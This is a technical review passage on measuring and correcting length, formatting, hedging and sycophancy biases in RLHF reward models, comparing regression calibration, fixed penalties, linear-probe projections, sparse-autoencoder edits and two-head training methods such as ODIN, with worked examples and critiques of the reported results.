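All of these regressions are observational. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. If that happens often, γ for length includes some of the value of good explanations, and the correction removes that value from the scores of the models that write them.

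### Calibrating a reward model's scores

A leaderboard needs one corrected number for each model, while a reward model needs a corrected score for every response. Huang and colleagues therefore work with the scores directly. They assume that each one is the sum of two parts:

reward = calibrated reward + b(length)

Here b is an unknown function of length in characters. To estimate it, they assume that average true quality is the same at every length, so any trend in average reward with length must come from b. They also assume that b changes gradually and that there are enough responses of every length to estimate it.

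For each response, the method goes through these steps:

1. Find the responses that are closest to it in length. With large datasets, the researchers use a third of the data.
2. Give each of these a weight that falls with distance. A response of exactly the same length has a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge of the group has 0.67, and one at the edge has 0.
3. Fit a straight line to the rewards in the group, using the weights, and read off the predicted reward at the response's own length.
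4. Reduce the weight of responses that lie far from the line and fit again, three times over.
5. Subtract the final prediction from the response's score.

Suppose the regression predicts a reward of 1.2 at 1,000 characters and 1.7 at 1,500. Subtracting these predictions lowers a 1,000-character answer's score from 1.6 to 0.4 and a 1,500-character answer's score from 2.0 to 0.3, so the shorter answer now ranks first. Because the line is fitted locally, b can take any smooth shape, such as rising steeply among short answers and leveling off among long ones. The method needs no preference labels, and it calibrates 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor. The researchers report that a few hundred responses are enough for an improvement.

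Local regression raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 2.9 points on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The 3.11-point gain in the abstract comes from subtracting a fixed length penalty before applying the regression. The source of the additional 0.2 points is unclear, because a fixed penalty per character is linear in length, and a local linear regression on the penalised scores should remove it completely, leaving the same calibrated rewards as without the penalty.

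The correction does improve accuracy, but RewardBench favours corrections of this kind. Always picking the shorter response would be right on 60% of its pairs, and on 90% of the pairs in its Chat Hard section. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, almost any correction towards short ones will therefore improve its results there. The researchers also varied how much of the predicted reward they subtracted. Subtracting 1.4 times the prediction worked best, which leaves a reward model that favours short answers.

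They also report that the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02. This confirms little more than that the code works. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, subtracting a fitted trend necessarily removes it from the data used for the fit, so a check on the same data can't fail.

Training policies on the calibrated rewards is a more demanding test. Huang and colleagues took 60,000 instructions with five responses each, used the reward model to pick the best and worst response to each instruction, and trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. They used two starting models and two reward models, FsfairX and GRM:

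| Policy and reward model | Controlled win rate, original reward | Controlled win rate, calibrated | Average characters, original → calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 → 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 → 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 → 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 → 1,780 |

The win rates here are AlpacaEval's length-controlled ones. Regressions on length adjusted both the training signal and the win rates, so if both regressions penalise useful detail as if it were padding, the win rates won't show that detail was lost. Eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning provide a partly independent check. DPO lowered the average score on them, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3, and calibrating the rewards made the drop smaller. This is some evidence that the calibrated policies didn't shorten their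 answers by leaving out substance, though most of these benchmarks don't require long answers. A 2026 re-test of the method under optimisation, described in a later section, was less encouraging.

### Mixing up prompts

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena compare answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues instead fit their regression to responses from all prompts together, so it is affected by the differences between prompts described in the previous section.

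The invented example with a capital city and an essay shows how subtracting a fitted line can worsen a bias. The reward model preferred the shorter answer to each prompt by 0.2, but essays were longer and had higher rewards, so a straight line through all four answers rises by 0.0039 per word. Subtracting that line lowers the 600-word essay's score by another 0.79 relative to the 400-word essay's, which increases the preference for the shorter essay from 0.2 to 0.99.

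A local fit would avoid this mistake here because the two groups of lengths are so far apart, but it can't when answers to different prompts overlap in length, as they do in any large dataset. The simplest fix is to regress differences in reward on differences in length between responses to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues do this when they calibrate GPT-4's pairwise judgments, where only the differences are available.

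### Fixed penalties

Many developers skip the regression and subtract a fixed amount for each character or token:

corrected reward = reward − α × length

Subtracting a fixed penalty per character assumes that the bias grows linearly with length and that the developer knows the slope. Huang and colleagues, following earlier work, used a penalty of 0.001 per character as a comparison. It did well in the two training runs, with win rates of 48.4% for Llama 3 with GRM and 67.5% for Gemma 2 with FsfairX, about two points below local regression.

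α is hard to choose because reward models have no common scale. At 0.001 per character, an extra 1,000 characters lower the score by 1 point. That penalty changes almost nothing if a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt typically differ by 20 points, but it decides nearly every comparison if they differ by half a point. Huang and colleagues saw both problems when they used eight reward models to rank the models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The penalty had no useful effect on one reward model and made another's ranking worse. They also measured how much the win rates varied when they asked the ranked models for concise or detailed answers. The variation was 12% to 38% with the fixed penalty, depending on the reward model, and 9% to 12% with local regression.

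The right α also depends on how much the responses differ in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs are within 600 characters of each other, compared with fewer than 40% of AlpacaEval pairs, so the same α has a greater effect on AlpacaEval. A fixed penalty is also the wrong correction for a reward model that already prefers short answers, as several newer ones do. A regression would give a negative slope and adjust the scores in the other direction.

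DPO has no separate reward scores to correct, but a penalty can go into its loss. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park and colleagues do this with a method known as R-DPO. We can derive it by subtracting α × length from the reward in the KL-penalised objective. At the optimum, the original reward is then

r = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) + α × length + a constant for the prompt

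Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss adds α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) inside the logistic function. When the chosen response is longer, this term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from that pair; it has more to learn when the chosen response is shorter. The developer still has to choose α.

ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues released in 2024, scores each response on several objectives, including verbosity. It subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, using the multiple that brings that score's correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. This avoids tuning by hand, but it assumes, as Huang and colleagues' regression does, that an unbiased score would be uncorrelated with the attribute.

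### When the regression removes quality

In the previous section's example the reward was r = q + 0.8L, with a correlation of 0.5 between quality q and length L. The regression slope was 1.3, although padding an answer raised its reward by only 0.8 per unit. A developer who subtracts the regression line is left with

r − 1.3L = q − 0.5L

The corrected reward has no correlation with length, so it passes the usual check. But the correction lowered its correlation with quality from 0.90 to 0.87, making it a worse measure of quality. If the developer had subtracted 0.8L instead, the correlation with quality would have been 1.

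In these data, an answer that is one unit longer than another is on average half a unit better. Under the corrected reward, it gains 0.5 for quality and loses 0.5 for length, so it scores the same as the shorter answer. The regression has overcorrected by removing the reward for whatever the longer answers did better. A policy could also raise its reward by cutting useful material, as long as it cut enough words in the process.

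How much harm the regression does depends on how closely quality and length go together in the audit data:

| Correlation of quality and length | Reward after regression | Correlation with quality before | Correlation with quality after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | q + 0.2L | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0 | q | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | q − 0.2L | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | q − 0.5L | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | q − 0.8L | 0.96 | 0.60 |

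The method works perfectly in the second row, which is the case Huang and colleagues assume. The regression still helps a great deal when the correlation is modest, but with this reward model it does more harm than good once the correlation passes about 0.46.

The reward after regression doesn't depend on how biased the reward model was to begin with. If we replace 0.8 with any other number, including zero, the result is still q − 0.5L when quality and length have a correlation of 0.5. Regression would therefore lower a perfect reward model's correlation with quality from 1 to 0.87. As the previous section showed, a reward model whose scores correlate weakly with length can still be strongly biased. Huang and colleagues nevertheless present it as an advantage that their method reverses few preferences in such models.

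The researchers recognise that length and quality should sometimes be related, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer, and that the corrected reward should then reflect length. For such cases they multiply the predicted reward by a constant before subtracting it. In our example with a correlation of 0.5, the right constant is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.6. With a correlation of −0.2, the slope is 0.6 and the right constant is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. This may explain why 1.4 worked best on RewardBench, where the shorter response is usually the better one. The best constant for one dataset can therefore be far too large for another, and finding the best constant requires labels of true quality.

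The same arithmetic applies to the leaderboards. AlpacaEval's model term captures how good a model is on average, but if the model's longer answers are also its better ones, φ will absorb some of that quality. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their metric assumes we want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. That can be reasonable for a leaderboard, but removing real quality along with length does more harm in a reward, because a policy will be trained on it.

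The subtraction also changes the scale of the reward. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 1.56 to 0.87. As Lamparth and colleagues note, KL-penalised training depends on the size of reward differences as well as their order, so the corrected reward has a weaker effect on the policy at the same β. A policy trained on it may write shorter answers partly because it has moved less from its starting point. A developer who wants a fair comparison should rescale the corrected reward before training.

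A developer could avoid overcorrection by rewriting a few hundred responses twice, as the previous section described, and subtracting the effect measured on those pairs instead of the regression slope across different answers. If the two estimates are close, the simpler regression is enough.

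## Probes and other corrections without retraining

A regression adjusts scores that the reward model has already produced. A developer who has the model's weights can intervene one step earlier. The final layer of a typical reward model, called the reward head, computes the score from a vector h of activations, often thousands of numbers long:

reward = w · h + b

The head computes the score as a weighted sum of the activations h, with weights w. If h carries information about length and w gives that information nonzero weight, length affects the score. The developer can look for length in h and remove it without retraining the network or measuring the length of each new response.

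### Finding a direction and projecting it out

A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations that tracks an attribute. To estimate one, the developer runs responses with and without the attribute through the reward model, averages the activations in each group, and takes the difference between the averages. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives the direction p, and p · h then measures how strongly the activations show the attribute. Projecting the direction out means subtracting that component:

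new h = h − (p · h) p

Suppose h has only two numbers. Concise answers average (2, 1), and padded versions of the same answers average (2.6, 1.8). The difference is p = (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. If the reward is twice the first number plus the second, three answers score as follows:

| Answer | Activations | Score | After projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | (2, 1) | 5.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 |
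| The same answer, padded | (2.6, 1.8) | 7.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 |
| A better answer, not padded | (3, 1) | 7.0 | (1.44, −1.08) | 1.8 |

For the concise answer, p · h is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the projection subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The projection removes the reward for padding, which had been as large as the reward for a real improvement, and the better answer now ranks first.

But the improvement is now worth 0.8 points instead of 2, because the step from (2, 1) to (3, 1) lies partly along p. The projection removes everything in that direction, so it overcorrects whenever the activations for quality and for the attribute overlap.

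With a linear head, the developer can get the same scores by changing the weights to w − (w · p) p, which here is (0.8, −0.6), instead of changing the activations. The correction then adds no computation when the model runs.

### Three biases that a probe reduced

Fein and colleagues tried this on the five reward models introduced earlier. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the oldest uses the language model DeBERTa.

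For length, they had a language model write a correct solution of about 171 words to grade-school maths problems, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one of about 477 words. The probe was the difference between the verbose and concise correct solutions. They then checked how often each reward model scored a correct solution above the incorrect one.

The uncertainty test measured how much less often the reward model chose the correct answer over a wrong one when "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" was put in front of an answer. The table shows this penalty in percentage points, averaged over four question sets, alongside the accuracies (in %) from the length test. Each cell gives the value before and after projection.

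| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Penalty for hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 0.8 |

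The same procedure removed DeBERTa's bias toward verbose solutions and reduced the newer models' bias against them, though the change for Skywork Llama was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's 83.7% had come almost entirely from its bias toward length, and without that bias the model did no better than chance on these problems.

The instruction for the verbose rewrites was to add explanation and context as well as words, so the length probe may include some of the value of explanation. This overlap matters little in maths, where a solution is right or wrong, but it could matter in open-ended answers.

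Correcting for uncertainty with a probe left some useful information in the reward model. On questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork Llama originally nearly always preferred a direct answer to a hedged version of the same answer, whether or not it could pick out the right answer. After the projection, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% of the time on questions it got wrong.

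A related test shows that a full projection can remove too much. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the rank correlation between the level the reward model preferred and its accuracy. For Skywork Qwen 8B, projecting out the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the AllenAI model, removing half of the component along these directions raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing all of it lowered the correlation to 0.10. The developer therefore has to tune the strength of the projection for each reward model.

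Position bias was harder to remove. When the correct option on maths questions moved between A, B, C and D, DeBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points, which the projection cut to 4.3. Skywork Llama's standard deviation was 7.6 points before the projection and 7.7 after.

### Side effects and selection among 64 answers

On RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, average accuracy was 70.1% without the corrections and 69.3% with the length, position and uncertainty corrections combined. The researchers statistically ruled out a loss of more than 5 points, but a smaller loss could still matter because the top five models on the leaderboard are all within about 5 points of each other.

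The projection can also shrink the scores. For one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2, with almost no change in accuracy. As with regression, a developer should rescale the corrected reward before using it in KL-penalised training.

The results for the AllenAI model also show why a pooled correlation is an unreliable measure of length bias. The model's accuracy dropped by 25 points when the correct solution was verbose, yet its scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of +0.37 with length. A regression on those scores would have subtracted still more reward from long answers. The length probe instead raised the correlation to 0.44.

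Fein and colleagues also compared their probe with Huang and colleagues' local regression in best-of-N selection, using 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The regression reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04, as designed. The within-prompt correlation was 0.10 without any correction, 0.12 with the regression and 0.04 with the probe. For four of the five reward models, the answers selected with the probe had a length-controlled win rate above 50% against the uncorrected model's selections. For the AllenAI model, the win rate was 46%.

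For this test, the researchers estimated a new probe from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 other prompts. Because the probe is estimated from different answers, it can, like the regression slope, capture differences in quality that correlate with length. That may be why the AllenAI model's selections got worse, though the paper doesn't test this.

On maths problems, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other models changed by at most 0.2 points. Their within-prompt correlations with length were already close to zero, so there was little to correct. A later section describes a re-test of the probe under optimisation.

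### Why sycophancy and model style resist

To study sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question. A good reward model should score agreement with the user above disagreement only when the suggestion is correct. They estimated a probe from answers that agreed and disagreed with the user, then projected it out.

This reduced agreement with wrong suggestions in 17 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set. But it also reduced agreement with right suggestions on questions the model otherwise got wrong, in 18 of the 20. For Skywork Qwen 8B on a set of varied reasoning tasks, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, and agreement with right ones fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the AllenAI model in maths, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while agreement with right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

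This is probably because the activations have a direction for agreeing with the user but no clear one for agreeing when the user is wrong. The researchers checked this by training a linear classifier on the activations, removing the direction it found, and training a second one. They report AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance.

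| Classes to separate | AUC at first | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Answer positions | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

One direction captures most of what a linear classifier can find about length, uncertainty and position. The exception is length in the smallest Skywork model, where the AUC was still 0.77 after removing one direction. For sycophancy, a classifier can barely separate harmful from helpful agreement, so there is no suitable direction to remove.

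For model style, the researchers measured how much more probable a response was under each of ten language models than under the other nine, then correlated this with the reward over 4,800 responses. The average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, while other styles lowered the score.

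Fein and colleagues argue that a single projection can't fix style bias because style is entangled with content and its effect depends on the prompt. The argument is plausible, but the AUCs support it only weakly. DeBERTa's AUC for style falls from 0.73 to 0.54 after one removal, much like its result for position. The evidence that sycophancy is hard to correct linearly is stronger, since they tried the correction and measured its side effects.

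### Subtracting a sycophancy score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had earlier reported success with a linear probe on the same attribute. They trained a classifier on a reward model's activations to tell sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, then used its output as a penalty:

corrected reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score

They chose λ on a separate set of poems with 32 pieces of feedback each. Among feedback on the same poem, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward, so the original reward still had more influence.

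In the two-dimensional example, subtracting λ times p · h with λ = 2 gives the same scores as the projection. A larger λ would make the reward fall as padding increases. A projection only removes a direction's contribution to the reward, whereas a penalty can make the reward fall as the attribute increases, even if the reward model was neutral to start with.

In the main test, a chat model gave feedback on 300 poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive than when the user gave no opinion. Papadatos and Freedman measured the positivity gap, which is the share of liked poems that got more positive feedback minus the share of disliked poems that did. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap of about zero. As N rose to 32, best-of-N selection with the original reward widened the gap, while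 selection with the corrected reward narrowed it.

They didn't measure the quality of the selected feedback and left the trade-off between control and performance to future work, so we can't tell whether the feedback became more honest or just less responsive to the user. The missing measure may also explain the apparent conflict with Fein and colleagues, whose probe usually reduced harmful agreement too. That probe's drawback showed up only because Fein and colleagues also tested cases in which the user was right, and feedback on a poem has no such cases.

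### Switching off formatting features

A difference of averages gives one direction per attribute. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown, a simple formatting markup, and then produce plain-text versions with the same words. Removing markup changes the content far less than padding does, so these pairs isolate the attribute unusually well.

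They looked for features that were consistently more active in the Markdown versions, set the top ten to zero, and rebuilt the activations from the rest. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

Most of the formatting features were in the second to fourth layers of the network. The method needs an autoencoder already trained on the underlying language model. The autoencoder's reconstruction became unreliable after the tenth layer, so the method may be less useful for attributes that only the later layers represent.

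### BiasReducer

*BiasReducer*, from September 2026, covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It changes only w, the weights of the reward head, in three stages:

1. Train an encoder on the differences in activations between chosen and rejected responses, with one output for each attribute. The text signals and rewrites described earlier teach the outputs what to track and which direction counts as more of it. An extra output captures changes that all rewrites share, so that the encoder doesn't count them as part of an attribute.
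2. For each attribute, find the direction C in which activations vary with its output, and choose how much of w's component along C to remove. The method picks the amount that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points.
3. For a new dataset, rank the attributes by how strongly the original reward varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. One version applies the top edit. The other combines up to four, within the same 2-point limit.

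The last stage uses responses and scores but no preference labels. For one Skywork model, it put sycophancy first on RM-Bench and length first on a set of chatbot conversations, but the method can correct only the seven attributes on its list. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* is similarly limited to five attributes: length, paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.

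The researchers compared the edits with two ways of fine-tuning the same reward models, one based on RRM, an augmentation method that a later section describes, and one that used their own rewritten pairs. The table gives average accuracy (in %) over five reward models:

| Test set | Original | RRM-based | Rewritten pairs | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
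| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is the least convincing because that test set contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting. Always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%, so any penalty on length helps.

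The method can also reverse a bias, as it did on this test set when it removed 1.5 times the length component from one Skywork model. This left the reward's link to the length direction with the opposite sign and half its original strength. Testing on pairs where the longer answer is better would show whether this overcorrects. On JudgeBiasBench, which covers a wider range of superficial attributes, the RRM-based fine-tuning beat the edits on two of the five reward models.

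Policy training gives better evidence. The researchers trained two small language models with the original and edited versions of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge their answers to 100 new prompts. With the edited reward, the share of needlessly wordy answers fell from 74% to 58% for one language model and from 70% to 55% for the other. Sycophantic answers fell from 8% to 4% and from 11% to 3%, though these changes amount to only a handful of answers. Quality, on a scale of 1 to 10, rose from 4.29 to 4.53 for one language model and stayed at about 4.0 for the other. RM-Mistral-7B gained the most from the edits on two of the three test sets, so other reward models may benefit less.

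### When to use these corrections

These methods suit a developer who has a trained reward model, access to its activations, and responses that differ in the spurious attribute but otherwise match closely. A few hundred examples can be enough, since Fein and colleagues used about 500 questions per dataset for most of their probes.

The attribute also has to be close to linear in the activations. The developer can test this by removing the direction and training a new classifier on held-out examples. If the new classifier still separates the two groups, one projection isn't enough, and the developer can remove further directions at the risk of losing more quality. If the original classifier couldn't separate the groups before anything was removed, it found no usable direction, and the developer will probably have to retrain the reward model.

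Passing this test doesn't show that the correction is harmless. The developer also needs to check that the corrected model still rewards the attribute in examples where it is appropriate, such as agreeing with a user who is right or giving a long answer to a question that calls for one.

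## Training separate heads for quality and for the attribute

Regressions and probes correct a reward model after it has learned to reward length. A developer who trains the reward model can act earlier by giving length its own output. During training, the length output and the main output jointly predict which response the rater chose. The developer then discards the length output and uses the main one as the reward. If the length output already accounts for the raters' preference for long answers, the main output is less likely to learn it.

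### Using a small network to absorb the bias

*Loose lips sink ships* describes an early version with two separate networks. The main expert is a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the "bias-only" expert has 560 million parameters. The researchers combine them as a product of experts, a technique that multiplies the two networks' predictions. In its standard form, each expert gives a difference d between the scores of responses A and B, and multiplying and rescaling their probabilities gives

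P(A preferred to B) = σ(d main + d bias)

Suppose the bias-only expert scores the longer response 1.5 higher and the main expert scores both the same. Together they give the longer response an 82% chance of being chosen. The gradient on the main expert's score difference then has magnitude 0.18 if the rater chose the longer response and 0.82 if the rater chose the shorter one. Without the bias-only expert, it would be 0.5 in both cases. The main expert therefore learns most from pairs in which length predicts the wrong choice.

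The loss has no term for length, so the researchers had to make length the easiest feature for the small network to learn. They gave that network a higher learning rate and added random noise to its representation of each token. The noise obscures the tokens' meaning but doesn't change their number.

The separation seems to have worked reasonably well. When the researchers trained a policy on the bias-only expert alone, its answers averaged 684 in length, almost as long as the 689 for a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. A separate reward model scored the bias-only policy's answers lower than the starting model's. But the small network can learn any simple pattern, including a useful one. In a test of different sizes, the bias-only expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, close to the main expert's 67.5%. A bias-only expert that accurate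 has probably learned a good deal about quality, and discarding it could lose that knowledge.

The correction removed only part of the length bias. Reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 513 to 689 with the ordinary reward, and to 586 with the corrected reward. The three reward models' correlations with length fell from 0.18–0.39 to 0.15–0.30. People preferred answers from the policy trained with the corrected reward 57% of the time over those from the ordinary policy, counting ties as half, though they judged only a limited number of answers.

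### ODIN's two heads

*ODIN* replaces the second network with a second reward head and measures length directly. Both heads read the same activations h:

quality score = w_Q · h

length score = w_L · h

The training loss has three parts:

1. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores.
2. The correlation loss rewards the length head for tracking length and penalises the quality head for doing so. With ρ for the Pearson correlation across a batch, it is |ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length). The developer computes it once for the chosen responses and once for the rejected ones.
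3. The orthogonality loss is |w_Q · w_L|. It is zero when the two sets of weights are at right angles, so that moving the activations along w_L leaves the quality score unchanged.

The ranking loss can't separate the heads, because the sum of their scores equals the score of a single head with weights w_Q + w_L. The other two losses have to separate them. Shrinking w_Q to zero would satisfy both of those losses, so *ODIN* also uses weight normalisation to fix the size of each head's weights. After training, the developer drops the length head and uses only the quality score in reinforcement learning. No label defines quality for the quality head, a limitation that a later section discusses.

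Like the projection in the previous section, the orthogonality loss makes the reward head perpendicular to a length direction. Here, however, the network is still training, so its activations can adapt. If quality and length initially overlap in h, training can in principle separate them.

### The correlation loss for four responses

Suppose a batch contains four pairs from four different prompts, and the chosen responses have these scores:

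| Prompt | Tokens | Quality head | Length head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 300 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

To get the first correlation, we subtract the average length from each length and the average quality score from each score. The lengths become −150, −50, 50 and 150, and the quality scores become −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying each length by its score and adding the products gives 225 − 25 − 25 + 225 = 400. The squared lengths add up to 50,000 and the squared scores to 5, so the correlation is 400 / √(50,000 × 5) = 0.80. The same calculation for the length head gives 300 / √(50,000 × 2) = 0.95. The loss is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15.

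The lowest possible loss is −1, which occurs when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. We can reach it without changing the sums of the two scores, so the ranking loss stays the same. The length head would score the responses 1.4, 2.8, 4.2 and 5.6, and the quality head would score them −0.4, 1.2, −1.2 and 0.4.

Those quality scores are the residuals from regressing the sums on length. If the sum stays fixed, ODIN's ideal solution is therefore the regression from an earlier section, carried out during training. It can overcorrect for the same reason.

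The network can also remove the correlation by shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. Suppose prompts 3 and 4 call for long answers, and the network subtracts 2 from the quality score of every answer to those prompts. The quality scores become 1, 3, 0 and 2, and their correlation with length is exactly zero. But the shift doesn't change any comparison between two answers to the same prompt, so a policy gains as much from padding as before. Bradley-Terry training leaves the network free to make such shifts, so a near-zero correlation across a batch is weak evidence that the length bias has gone.

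### How much length bias ODIN removed

The reward model in *ODIN* started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and trained on about 22,000 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, shows how closely the order of the scores follows the order of the lengths. The table gives it with the reward models' accuracy on test pairs:

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
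|---|---|---|
| Kendall correlation of length and reward | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The Pearson correlation after the correction was −0.03. By these measures the bias has almost disappeared at a cost of 0.9 points of accuracy.

In the last two rows, the removal of length bias looks less complete. People chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Combining that share with the two accuracies shows that the ordinary reward model scored the longer response higher in about 78% of pairs, and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN's preference for longer answers to the same prompt is weaker than the ordinary model's, but still seems stronger than people's. We would expect this if training had removed some of the correlation with length by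 shifting scores between prompts, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

The orthogonality loss made little difference to these accuracies, which were 83.3% and 44.8% without it. The paper reports that the loss still led to better policies.

The main evidence comes from those policies. The researchers trained many of them with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the reward for the policy's greedy answer to the same prompt. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts with Vicuna-7B's, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then plotted each policy's score against its average answer length and drew a line through the best results at each length. Comparing policies at equal length stops a policy from winning just because GPT-4 favours long answers.

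For both algorithms, ODIN's line was above the ordinary reward's at every average length from 210 tokens up. Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens. The ordinary reward had some advantages in this comparison, since its line included runs with a length penalty and with clipped rewards, and the researchers spent more computing power on it. A length penalty alone improved the results, but less than ODIN did.

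Eight college students also rated answers to 60 prompts from pairs of policies whose answers had about the same average length. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths tested, by a wider margin at longer lengths. The students had instructions to value brevity and directness, which may have helped ODIN even with average length held equal. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the two kinds of policy differed by about one point at most.

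### Less favourable re-implementations

Other groups have trained their own versions of ODIN, with mixed results. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) used the same starting model but trained it on WebGPT. When GPT-4o compared the ODIN policy's answers with those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, ODIN won 28%, tied 41% and lost 31%.

The gap of 3 points is probably within the noise. The reported shares for the two halves of the test are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts in each half. In that case ODIN won 28 comparisons and lost 31, and it would take about 2,500 prompts to distinguish such a gap from zero. ODIN's answers were also shorter, averaging 206 against 261, and the comparison didn't adjust for length. If GPT-4o favours long answers, ODIN could win a comparison that did.

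The choice of dataset may matter too. The accuracy of ODIN's reward model fell 4.3 points here, from 62.2% to 57.9%, compared with 0.9 points in the original paper. Singhal and colleagues found the heaviest dependence on length in WebGPT, so removing length from a reward model trained on that dataset may leave little other signal.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) reports a worse result for ODIN, whose policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.19%, compared with 18.97% for the baseline. The starting model's rate was 16.97%, so reinforcement learning with ODIN's reward made the policy worse. Length control rules out the objection that GPT-4o preferred the longer responses.

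Overcorrection could cause this if it weakened the quality head's link to quality so much that optimising the head damaged the answers. A coding mistake or poor settings could also cause it, and Lamparth and colleagues say they can't rule out a failed re-implementation. Reproducing the original result on OpenAssistant first, then changing the dataset, would help separate these explanations. The paper was also testing a competing method of its own, based on counterfactual training pairs, and researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than its rivals.

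A third group, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), got slightly positive results in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They tested ODIN with two language models, using both best-of-8 and DPO. ODIN raised the length-controlled win rate in all four cases, by 3.1 points in one and by 0.4 to 0.6 in the others.

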